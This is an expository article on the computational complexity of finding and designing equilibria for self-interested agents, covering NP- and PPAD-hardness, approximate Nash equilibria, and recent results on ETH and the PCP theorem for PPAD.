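# The computational complexity of designing objectives and mechanisms for agents

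## The designer's problem and how its difficulty is measured

Algorithmic game theory is the branch of computer science that studies how hard it is to work out what self-interested agents will do, and to set things up so that their actions lead to good outcomes. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to make some number large, such as a bidder in an auction, a firm, a piece of software or a robot running a learned policy. That number is given by the agent's objective, a function that assigns a value to every outcome. The designer is whoever chooses the agents' objectives, payments or rules before the agents act.

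Take a warehouse with fifty robots, some of which the operator owns and some of which it leases from other firms. The operator has five tasks:

- Predict what the robots will do once they share the aisles.
- Choose objectives for the robots it owns. If each earns reward for its own deliveries, they may block one another; if all earn reward for the fleet's total, no single robot learns much about its own contribution.
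- Elicit what it does not know, such as the leasing firms' true cost per trip, which those firms have a reason to overstate.
- Set payments, so that honest reports and useful work are worth the other firms' while.
- Check, if the robots learn on the job, that the learning ends up where the plan assumed it would.

Each task is a computational problem whose input is a description of the agents and whose output is a prediction, an objective or a payment rule. Similar-looking tasks can take vastly different amounts of time to solve.

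### A game with a good and a bad equilibrium

A game consists of a set of agents and, for each agent, a set of strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the agents' strategies. Gilboa and Zemel (1989) give this standard definition in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* before studying how much computation it takes to solve a game. The smallest interesting games have two agents with two strategies each. In the game below, the first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff and the second is the column agent's.

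| | Cooperate | Play safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Play safe** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs. It is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both play safe, and 3 if only one cooperates.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each agent such that no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is one, since an agent that switched to safety would drop from 4 to 3. Mutual safety is another, since an agent that switched to cooperation would drop from 3 to 0. Both are pure equilibria, meaning that neither agent randomises. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent cooperates with probability 3/4. Cooperating then yields 3 on average (three quarters of 4), the same as safety, so neither agent gains by changing. Expected welfare is 6, the same as under mutual safety. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite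 game has at least one equilibrium if agents may randomise.

The operator can know every payoff exactly and still not know what will happen. Cooperating is the better choice only for an agent that puts the chance of the other's cooperation above 3/4, so modest doubt on either side is enough to make the safe action sensible for both. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) studies a close relative of this game, in which the lone cooperator gets 1 instead of 0, and warns that agents which learn independently, with some noise, favour the less risky equilibrium over the one with higher payoffs. So rather than just finding an equilibrium, the designer wants to know whether there is one with welfare of at least 8 and whether the bad one is the only one.

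Real agents are rarely at an exact equilibrium, so theorists also use approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by deviating, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If both agents here cooperate with probability 0.9, each averages 3.54 and could get 3.6 by always cooperating. Dividing the gain of 0.06 by the largest payoff gives an epsilon of 0.015.

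### What counts as hard

The difficulty of computing an equilibrium matters when somebody has to compute it. Gilboa and Zemel concede that it does not matter for some uses, since a biological population may settle into a steady state without anybody calculating it. But if agents negotiate the equilibrium as an agreement, or a third party suggests it to them, a person or machine with limited resources has to compute it. The designer is in this position. In *Computational foundations of the human world*, Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) extend the point to welfare, arguing that if finding the socially best allocation takes exponential time, its efficiency is irrelevant in practice.

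Complexity theorists measure running time against the size of the input, roughly the number of digits needed to write it down. For each size they take the slowest case, the input on which the algorithm needs the most steps. This is the worst-case convention, and nearly every result in the field uses it. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³, bounds its steps. Such algorithms count as efficient, and the reason is the way the alternatives grow (logarithms here are to base 2):

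| n | n² | n^(log n) | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 256 | 65,536 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

At a billion steps a second and n = 64, n^(log n) steps take about 69 seconds and 2^n steps take about 585 years. At n = 256, n^(log n) steps also take about 585 years, while n² steps take less than a tenth of a millisecond. Theorists call n^(log n) quasi-polynomial. It falls between polynomial and exponential, and several problems about approximate equilibria seem to belong in this category.

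Some problems have solutions that are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group quickly, but no known method finds one significantly faster than trying every group of 300. NP is the class of yes/no problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. P is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

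A reduction is a fast way to turn every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer, so any fast method for B gives a fast method for A. Gilboa and Zemel built a reduction from the friendship problem to the designer's question about good equilibria. Their construction takes a network of n people and a target size k and produces a two-agent game with 2n strategies per agent. The game has an equilibrium that gives both agents a payoff of at least a certain threshold exactly when the network contains k mutual friends. In that equilibrium, each agent picks one of the k friends at random. A fast general method for finding good equilibria would therefore also find the 300 Facebook users. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and the designer's question is NP-hard.

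NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which nobody had proved by early December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when a stronger assumption was refuted, then raised it by one point when Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

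The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a 1999 conjecture, held that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions that each mention at most three variables. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in October 2026, though with an exponent only slightly below linear. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many lower bounds derived from ETH still hold, with marginally smaller exponents, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis. This weaker conjecture from 1990 says that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to the input length raised to a fixed power below one. NP-hardness results never relied on ETH, but some of the sharper results about equilibria did.

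### Harder classes, and partial answers

Some of a designer's problems are not yes/no questions, and some are probably much harder than problems in NP. The table lists classes from the easiest to the one theorists believe is hardest. The NP example comes from Gilboa and Zemel, and the others follow Garrido-Merchán's survey of the complexity of games.

| Class | What its problems ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
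| PPAD | Find a solution that must exist, because a path in a directed graph has to end somewhere | Find any Nash equilibrium |
| NP | Is there a solution that a computer can check in polynomial time? | Does a two-agent game have an equilibrium that pays each agent at least r? |
| #P | How many such solutions are there? | Compute each member's share of the credit in a weighted vote (its Shapley value) |
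| PSPACE | Anything a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Plan a fixed number of steps for one agent that sees only part of its surroundings |
| NEXP | Is there a solution that a computer can check in exponential time? | Plan the same for two or more agents with a shared reward |

*On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) gives the defining problem of PPAD, the least familiar of these classes. In this problem, called End-of-Line, two small circuits describe a huge graph by computing the next and previous node for any given node. The input includes one end of a path, and the task is to find another end or a place where the two circuits are inconsistent. An answer always exists, so deciding whether one exists is trivial, but finding one may still mean following a path through exponentially many nodes.

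#P deserves more respect than its one line suggests. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a whole hierarchy of classes stacked on top of NP reduces to counting, and whether a computer can do that counting in polynomial time remains open even after the algebraic result. NEXP is the exception to all the conditional talk. Garrido-Merchán points out that NEXP-hardness excludes a polynomial-time algorithm outright, with no unproved assumption.

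A designer who cannot achieve the best outcome may accept one close to it. An algorithm has approximation ratio c if its output is always within a factor c of the best possible, as defined in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001). Approximation can itself be NP-hard below a certain ratio. For the scheduling problem in that paper, a polynomial-time algorithm gets within a factor 2 of the shortest finishing time when the machines' speeds are known, but getting within any factor below 3/2 is NP-hard. This loss comes from limited computation. The price of anarchy measures the loss from self-interest, as the ratio of welfare at the worst equilibrium to the best achievable welfare. In the two-by-two game it is 6/8, and more computing power does not improve it unless the designer changes the game.

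All of these labels can be misleading about difficulty in practice. A hardness proof needs only some hard inputs, which may be contrived, and Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could work well on the problems people care about. Conversely, an algorithm with a better asymptotic running time may be no faster at practical sizes, because that running time describes only long-run growth. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of the type that refuted ETH bring no gain on general 3-SAT until the formula has around 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

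### How the game is written down

Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input, so the measured difficulty of a problem depends on how one writes the game down. A payoff table for n agents with two actions each has 2ⁿ cells, one for every joint action, and each cell holds n payoffs. The table has 1,024 cells for ten agents, more than a billion for thirty, and about 10¹⁵ for the fifty warehouse robots. With five actions each, ten agents already have 9,765,625 joint actions, by Garrido-Merchán's count.

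Some algorithms that count as efficient are therefore impractical when there are many agents. For example, a program can find every pure equilibrium by going through the table cell by cell and checking whether any agent would gain by switching. This takes time polynomial in the size of the table, but the table for fifty robots is too large to go through.

Large games that people write down in practice have structure that allows a shorter description. In a graphical game, each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of a few neighbours. A hundred agents with two actions and three neighbours each need 1,600 numbers instead of 100 × 2¹⁰⁰. In a polymatrix game, each agent plays a separate two-agent game with every other agent and adds up the payoffs, which takes 39,600 numbers for a hundred agents with two actions each. In a congestion game, the payoff from a resource, such as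 an aisle, depends only on how many agents use it, so fifty robots and twenty aisles need 1,000 numbers.

The short description changes the problem's complexity, usually for the worse. The cell-by-cell search still visits 2ⁿ joint actions, but because the input is now much smaller, the running time is exponential in the input size. A polynomial-time method is unlikely to exist in general, because deciding whether a graphical game has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard. But structure can also help. Garrido-Merchán cites an algorithm that finds a correlated equilibrium (defined below) in polynomial time for graphical, polymatrix and congestion games, without writing out the full table. Whether an equilibrium is easy or hard to compute therefore depends on how the game is represented.

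### Where the field came from

Gilboa and Zemel (1989) studied the complexity of six yes/no questions about Nash and correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random and privately recommends to each agent its part, and no agent gains by disobeying. All six questions are NP-hard for Nash equilibria. For correlated equilibria, five of them can be answered in polynomial time when the input is the full payoff table, including whether some equilibrium gives every agent a payoff of at least r and whether the equilibrium is unique. The sixth, whether there is an equilibrium in which each agent uses at most k strategies, is NP-hard for correlated equilibria too. Gilboa and Zemel thought it unlikely that the existing proofs that a Nash equilibrium exists would yield a polynomial-time way to find one.

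Nisan and Ronen came to the subject from computer science, in a 1999 conference paper that became the 2001 article. Computer scientists had assumed that the machines in a network would follow the protocol, apart from faulty or malicious ones. But machines on the Internet belong to different owners, who may prefer not to forward other people's data or lend out idle processors. Nisan and Ronen therefore combined an algorithm with payments. Each agent holds private information, such as its cost. The mechanism collects reports from the agents, picks an outcome and pays them. It is truthful if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The new difficulty was to design mechanisms that were both truthful and fast to compute.

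Christos Papadimitriou's programme joined the two lines of work by treating the central ideas of economics as computational objects. In 1994 he defined PPAD, a class of search problems in which a mathematical argument guarantees that a solution exists but gives no quick way to find it. In 1999 he and Elias Koutsoupias proposed measuring how much welfare a system loses at its worst equilibrium, using a ratio later called the price of anarchy. Gilboa and Zemel had left open how hard it is to find a single Nash equilibrium, whatever its quality. Work in the mid-2000s showed that this problem is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class, even with only two agents.

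## Computing a Nash equilibrium

Nash's 1951 proof that every finite game has an equilibrium starts from a rule for adjusting strategies. Each agent calculates how much better each action would do than its current mixture, adds any gain to that action's probability, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose both agents in the cooperation game above cooperate with probability 1/2. Cooperating yields 2, playing safe yields 3, and the mixture yields 2.5. Playing safe has a gain of 0.5, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If both agents cooperate with probability 3/4 instead, no action has a gain, so the probabilities stay the same.

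An equilibrium is exactly a point that the rule leaves unchanged. At least one exists because the rule is continuous and, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous function from a solid cube or ball to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. But repeating the rule does not always lead to an equilibrium, since the strategies can circle forever.

### The end of a line

End-of-Line, the path-following problem that defines PPAD, shows how a proof can guarantee that a solution exists without giving an efficient way to find it. Its graph has a node for every n-bit string. There is an edge from u to v if the successor circuit maps u to v and the predecessor circuit maps v back to u. Each node therefore has at most one edge in and one edge out, so the graph consists of paths, loops and isolated nodes. The all-zeros node has an edge out and none in. The path that starts there cannot run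 back into itself, so it must end at another node. The task is to find that node or an end of any other path.

Following the path always works, but with n = 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰ nodes, so it could take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Nobody knows a general way to find the end of the path faster by studying the circuits.

The classic algorithm for two-agent games, published by Lemke and Howson in 1964, follows a path of this kind. Each node is a pair of strategies that meets all the equilibrium conditions except possibly one, and has at most one successor and one predecessor. The path ends at an exact equilibrium. The algorithm is quick on many games, but Savani and von Stengel constructed games on which it takes exponentially many steps. The existence of such a path also shows that the two-agent problem belongs to PPAD. With three or more agents, the exact probabilities may be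 irrational (in a small poker game of Nash's they involve √321), so the problem is to find an approximate equilibrium to a given precision.

### Hard, but not NP-hard

NP-hardness is the wrong notion for this problem because an equilibrium always exists. A reduction from 3-SAT to finding an equilibrium would turn every formula into a game, and any equilibrium of that game would reveal whether the formula has a solution. For a formula with no solution, the equilibrium would be a short, easily checked proof that there is none. Most theorists believe that not all unsatisfiable formulas have such proofs (NP ≠ coNP), so finding an equilibrium is almost certainly not NP-hard.

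PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. If P = NP, every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, but PPAD could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP. Some of the evidence that PPAD is hard comes from cryptography. *Finding a Nash Equilibrium Is No Easier Than Breaking Fiat-Shamir* constructs hard End-of-Line-type instances from the Fiat-Shamir heuristic, which makes an interactive proof non-interactive by replacing the verifier's random challenges with the output of a hash function. The heuristic has held up in practice for over three decades, but mostly for protocols with a fixed number of rounds, whereas this construction uses a protocol with n rounds. Cryptographers have since derived PPAD-hardness from the subexponential hardness of learning with errors, a lattice problem behind much post-quantum encryption. Another derivation originally assumed both ETH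 and the hardness of a problem about bilinear groups, but since October 2026 it has not needed ETH.

### From a line to a game

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as End-of-Line. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm that turns the two circuits of an End-of-Line instance into a game, and any equilibrium of that game reveals the end of a path.

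They first drew the graph inside a three-dimensional cube divided into exponentially many tiny cells. Each edge becomes a thin line through the cells, and three dimensions leave enough room for the lines to pass without touching. They then defined a function that moves every point of the cube by a small displacement. Almost everywhere, the displacement is a small multiple of (−1, −1, −1), but the cells around each line have displacements in the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A point stays put only if the displacements around it cancel out, which requires all four vectors. The construction brings all four together only at the ends of lines, so finding an approximate fixed point means finding an end.

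The next step was to build a game that computes this function. It has many agents with two actions each, and an agent's probability of playing action 1 stands for a number between 0 and 1. Small groups of agents, called gadgets, do arithmetic on these numbers. An addition gadget has input agents x and y, an output agent z and a go-between w:

- w earns x + y (the sum of the inputs' probabilities) for playing 0, and z's probability for playing 1.
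- z earns 1 if its action differs from w's, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the inputs x and y are 0.3 and 0.5, which sum to 0.8. If z played 1 with probability 0.9, w would prefer action 1 because 0.9 is more than 0.8, but z would then do best to always play 0, a contradiction. If z played 1 with probability 0.7, w would prefer action 0 and z would do best to always play 1, which is also a contradiction. The only stable probability is 0.8, where w is indifferent and plays each action with equal probability. In every equilibrium, therefore, z plays 1 with probability x + y, capped at 1.

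Other gadgets copy a number, multiply it by a constant, subtract, and compare two numbers. Comparison is unreliable when the numbers are nearly equal, because both agents involved are then indifferent and may output anything. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou dealt with this by evaluating the function at many points near the one of interest and averaging the results, so that only a few evaluations go wrong. Together, the gadgets read a point's coordinates, compute its displacement, and add that displacement to the point. Feeding the result back into the input agents forces the point to equal its own image, so every equilibrium encodes a fixed point.

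The last step reduced the huge number of agents in this game to a few representatives. Each representative stands for a group of the original agents, and chooses one member of its group and an action for that member. A high-stakes side game, similar to matching pennies, penalizes a representative that favours some members over others. The relative frequency of the two actions chosen for a member then encodes that member's probability.

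The first version used four representatives, and within months Chen and Deng reduced this to two. Their argument avoids gadgets that multiply two variables. In the remaining gadgets, such as the one for addition, the agents that stand for numbers (x, y and z) affect one another's payoffs only through a go-between (w), and the payoffs are sums of separate contributions. One representative can therefore act for all the agents that stand for numbers, and the other for all the go-betweens. So finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two-agent games written out as a full table.

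Accepting an approximate equilibrium does not make the problem much easier. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that finding even a 1/r-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard in a game with r actions per agent. Unless PPAD = P, no algorithm can find an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in both r and 1/ε, where ε is the most any agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) uses Chen, Deng and Teng's theorem as its starting point.

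### When one agent's gain is the other's loss

Two-agent zero-sum games are the great exception. Suppose a patrol robot and an intruder each choose aisle A or B, and the patrol's payoffs are as follows (the intruder's are the negatives):

| | Intruder in A | Intruder in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Patrol A** | 3 | −1 |
| **Patrol B** | −2 | 1 |

If the patrol chooses A with probability p, it gets on average 3p − 2(1 − p) against an intruder in A and −p + (1 − p) against one in B. It wants the largest v such that both payoffs are at least v. This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. The solution here is p = 3/7 and v = 1/7.

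The method works because an opponent that wants to minimise the patrol's payoff is completely predictable. In a general two-agent game, the hard part is finding which actions each agent uses with positive probability. Given those two sets of actions, a linear program finds the probabilities, but if each agent has 100 actions, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets for each.

In a two-agent zero-sum game, each agent gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, so the designer does not have to worry about which one the agents reach. With three agents, finding an equilibrium of a zero-sum game is as hard as finding one of a general two-agent game, because any two-agent game can be made zero-sum by adding a third agent that has only one action and receives minus the sum of the others' payoffs.

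### Finding a good equilibrium

A designer usually wants to know more than what one arbitrary equilibrium looks like, and Gilboa and Zemel's reduction already showed that asking for a high-paying one is NP-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2008), found a reduction from satisfiability that makes the situation look worse. From a formula with n variables (at least four) they built a symmetric two-agent game. Each agent names a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable or a clause, or else plays a default action. The payoffs are:

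- Two literals that do not contradict each other pay both agents n − 1.
- Naming a variable when the other agent names a literal pays n, or 0 if the literal belongs to that variable.
- Naming a clause when the other agent names a literal pays n, or 0 if the clause contains that literal.
- The default action pays n − 1 against anything else and leaves the other agent with 0. If both agents choose it, each gets a tiny positive amount, say 0.001.
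- In every other case an agent gets n − 4, for example when both name variables or both name clauses.

Suppose the formula has a solution, and each agent names one of its n true literals at random. Both get n − 1. An agent that switched to naming a variable would get n with probability (n − 1)/n, for an average of n − 1, so it would gain nothing. Naming a clause is no better, because every clause contains at least one true literal. Switching to the default action also gives n − 1. So this is an equilibrium, with welfare 2(n − 1).

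If the formula has no solution, every such arrangement leaves out some variable or violates some clause, and an agent can get more than n − 1 by naming that variable or clause. The only equilibrium is then for both agents to play the default action. With 50 variables, the best equilibrium has a welfare of either 98 or 0.002, and determining which is as hard as determining whether the formula has a solution. Since the tiny amount can be arbitrarily small, it is NP-hard to approximate the welfare of the best equilibrium within any constant factor. The same game shows that it is NP-hard to tell whether a game has more than one equilibrium.

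This matters more to a designer than PPAD-completeness. A designer who predicts behaviour by computing one equilibrium may find the default outcome, at 0.002, and have no efficient way to learn whether the agents could also have settled on 98.

### Approximation by sampling

Approximate equilibria are easier to find. In 2003 Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that every two-agent game has a simple one. Take an exact equilibrium of a game with n actions per agent and payoffs between 0 and 1. Draw k actions at random from each agent's equilibrium mixture, and let each agent play its k draws with equal weight. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent draws strays from its mean, the payoff of any given action against the draws differs from its payoff against the true mixture by more than ε/2 with probability at most

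2e^(−kε²/2).

The two agents have 2n actions between them, so the chance that at least one of these payoffs is off by more than ε/2 is at most 4n·e^(−kε²/2). If k > 2 ln(4n)/ε², this bound is less than 1, so there is some set of draws for which every payoff is accurate to within ε/2.

Those draws form an approximate equilibrium. Every action an agent drew was a best response to the original mixture. Against the draws, that action's payoff falls by at most ε/2, and the payoff of any alternative is at most ε/2 higher than the original best payoff. So no agent can gain more than ε by deviating.

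The algorithm tries every pair of lists of k actions and checks whether either agent could gain more than ε by deviating, so it can find an approximate equilibrium without first computing an exact one. There are at most n^(2k) pairs, so the running time is n^(O(log n/ε²)), which is quasi-polynomial for fixed ε. A designer can also use the search to find an approximate equilibrium with high welfare. Sampling changes each agent's payoff by at most ε/2, so the highest-welfare pair that passes the check has welfare at most ε below that of the best exact equilibrium.

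The method is unusable at practical sizes. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, k is 1,199, so each agent would draw 1,199 times from a list of 100 actions. At the same ε, the sample is smaller than the list only when there are more than about 1,800 actions.

### What polynomial time can buy

A polynomial-time algorithm by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou achieves ε = 1/2 for two agents. It picks any action for the row agent, finds the column agent's best response to it, and then finds the row agent's best response to that. The column agent plays its best response, and the row agent plays its initial action and its best response with probability 1/2 each. The row agent could gain at most 1/2 by deviating, because it already plays a best response half the time. The same bound holds for the column agent, whose action is a best response to the row agent's initial action, which is played half the time.

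This bound is exact in a game of pursuit where the row agent gets 1 for matching the column agent's move and the column agent gets 1 for not matching. If the row agent starts with left, the column agent responds with right, and the row agent's best response to that is right. The row agent then mixes left and right equally and earns 1/2, though it could earn 1 by always playing right.

Later algorithms lowered the guarantee to 0.382, 0.364 and 0.3393, and then, fifteen years later, to 1/3. In October 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095. Like its immediate predecessors, the algorithm minimises the larger of the two agents' possible gains, stopping when no small step reduces it further. It then mixes the resulting strategies with suitable best responses to build the final ones. The earlier guarantees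 were tight, as Li and Li point out, so progress required a new way of mixing the strategies rather than a more careful analysis. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed the candidate algorithms and developed the proof.

A guarantee of 0.31 is still poor for predicting behaviour, because an agent that could gain 31% of the payoff range by changing its strategy has a strong reason to do so. The best guarantee for three agents is 1/2, and the basic guarantee for k agents is 1 − 1/k, which approaches the trivial value of 1 as k grows.

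For some games with many agents, theorists know exactly which approximations of an equilibrium are hard to compute. In a graphical game with two actions per agent and payoffs between 0 and 1, an agent that tosses a fair coin gets the average of its two actions' payoffs, so it could gain at most 1/2 by choosing the better one. Coin tossing by all agents is therefore a 1/2-approximate equilibrium. Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below 1/2, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better constant than coin tossing does unless PPAD = P.

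The proof uses a problem that Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues introduced in *Pure-Circuit* (2022). Each node of a circuit with loops holds 0, 1 or a garbage value. Besides ordinary logic gates, the circuit has a PURIFY gate with two outputs. It copies a 0 or a 1 to both outputs, and if its input is garbage, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. Because the gates depend little on how accurately a game represents numbers, reductions from this problem tolerate large errors.

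The problem has also led to sharper results about generalised circuits, the loops of arithmetic gates used in the gadget proof. The first hardness result held for some tiny, unknown error per gate, and *Pure-Circuit* extended this to every error below 0.1. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) showed that the generalised-circuit problem is PPAD-complete for any error below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for errors of 1/6 or more.

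### Lower bounds for a few agents

Finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium for two agents and a constant ε is unlikely to be PPAD-hard, because the sampling algorithm would then solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time. Lower bounds therefore rely on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. Under this hypothesis, End-of-Line takes time 2^n when its circuits have total description length n, up to factors of log n in the exponent. Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, if the hypothesis holds, then for some small constant ε, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-agent game with N actions takes roughly N^(log N) time, so the sampling algorithm is close to optimal.

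A technique called birthday repetition explains the log N in the exponent. It converts a hard game of m agents, each interacting with at most three others, into a two-agent game. Each action in the new game consists of a block of about √m of the original agents and a choice of action for each of them. By the birthday paradox, two random blocks of this size are likely to contain a pair that interacts, so the new payoffs can test the old ones. The number of actions N is about 2^(√m), ignoring logarithmic factors, so m is about (log N)². Time 2^m for the original game then becomes N^(log N) for the new one.

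In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) extended the bound to shrinking values of ε. Ordinary birthday repetition gives an exponent of log N/ε, while the sampling algorithm's exponent is log N/ε². Golowich closed this gap by giving the two agents blocks of different sizes and letting the agent with the larger blocks choose from a small codebook of assignments instead of all of them. Halving ε therefore quadruples the exponent, up to lower-order terms.

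*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any ε below the trivial threshold of 1, there is a fixed number of agents for which the problem needs quasi-polynomial time, again under ETH for PPAD. Each agent in the game they construct names a sequence of joint actions from a smaller hard game. A filter repeatedly discounts the sequences that score badly, and an agent receives a payoff only if its sequence is never discounted. Few agents can receive one, so the average payoff is low. Yet unless the agents' strategies reveal an approximate equilibrium of the smaller game, every agent could get a payoff close to 1 by switching to a good sequence. The bound holds even if a fixed fraction of the agents, however large, may be far from their best response.

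In 2015 Braverman, Ko and Weinstein proved that, assuming ordinary ETH, finding an approximate equilibrium with close to the best welfare takes at least roughly N^(log N) time. The table lists the assumption behind each of these results and its status in early December 2026.

| Problem | Lower bound | Assumption | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or 1/N-approximate equilibrium, two agents | Not polynomial | PPAD ≠ P | Open |
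| Exact equilibrium with welfare above a threshold | Not polynomial | P ≠ NP | Open |
| ε below 1/2, two-action graphical games | Not polynomial | PPAD ≠ P | Open |
| Small constant ε, two agents (Rubinstein) | About N^(log N) | ETH for PPAD | Open |
| Shrinking ε, two agents (Golowich) | About N^(log N/ε²) | ETH for PPAD and PCP for PPAD | First open, second proved in October 2026 |
| Near-best welfare, small constant ε (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein) | About N^(log N) | ETH | Refuted; a slightly lower bound survives under the Satisfiability Hypothesis |

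### What the refutation of ETH changed

OpenAI announced its refutation of ETH on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic followed with a paper of its own. Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For clauses of any fixed length, the algorithm decides whether a formula with n variables has a solution, and even counts the solutions, in time

2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))),

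times a polynomial in the formula's size. OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, for a slightly weaker bound.

The saving grows very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the hidden constant, the factor log log n/√(log n) equals 1 at n = 65,536 and is still 3/4 at n = 2⁶⁴. The saving applies to satisfiability with short clauses, but Fortnow notes that it does not carry over to NP problems whose translation into 3-SAT greatly increases the number of variables, such as the travelling salesman problem.

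A lower bound that relied on ETH no longer has a proof, but it may still be true. Brunner and colleagues give a rule for converting such bounds to the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Their rule also covers reductions that take subexponential time, such as the birthday construction.

The reduction of Braverman, Ko and Weinstein turns a formula of size s into a game in which log N is about √s. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, solving the formula takes more than 2^(s^(1−δ)) steps for every fixed δ above 0, so solving the game must take more than 2^((log N)^(2−2δ)) steps, which is N^((log N)^(1−2δ)). The exponent is a little smaller than before but still grows without limit, so finding a near-best approximate equilibrium still takes more than polynomial time. According to *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), theorists disagree about whether Weak ETH, an equivalent form of the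 hypothesis, is a reasonable assumption.

ETH for PPAD is a separate conjecture, but the refutation also bears on it. Solving End-of-Line means finding a node, other than the starting one, at which the two circuits show a path ending. This is a satisfiability problem, and writing the circuits as a 3-SAT formula takes a number of variables proportional to n. The new algorithms therefore also solve End-of-Line in slightly subexponential time, and they would refute any version of the conjecture that required time 2^(cn) for a fixed c.

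The conjecture still stands because its original wording allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent, and Deng and colleagues point out that the savings are no larger than that. The same translation shows that if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is false, so is ETH for PPAD. Rubinstein's lower bound therefore depends on a stronger assumption than the repaired bound for near-best equilibria. PPAD-completeness does not depend on any form of ETH.

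### When most agents are nearly content

The gadget proof needs every gate to work, at least approximately, for an equilibrium to encode a fixed point. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* gives an efficient version of the proof, which reduces End-of-Line to a generalised circuit and then to a game in which each agent interacts with three others, but it has the same requirement. This is a weakness for large fleets, because a designer with a thousand robots might be satisfied if 990 of them had no reason to change their behaviour, and the gadget proof does not show that finding such an outcome is hard.

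In *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015), Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that, for some positive constants ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard to find values for a generalised circuit such that all but a fraction δ of the gates are correct to within ε. This PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is named after the PCP theorem for NP, which implies that satisfying nearly all of a formula's clauses can be as hard as satisfying every one. For games, the conjecture implies that it is hard to find a state in which most agents are close to their best response, even if the rest may do anything.

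OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the proof as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD", and it was one of 722 manuscripts in a release that Fortnow described in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Quasilinear means that the reduction from End-of-Line increases the problem's size only by logarithmic factors. Not every manuscript in the release has a Lean formalisation, and some papers still list this theorem as an assumption. Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026) intend to do so in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* until human experts have checked the proof.

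The small increase in size matters for lower bounds on running time. If a reduction squared the size of the problem, a bound of 2^n would shrink to 2^(√n). A quasilinear reduction weakens the bound only slightly, so Golowich's bound now relies only on ETH for PPAD.

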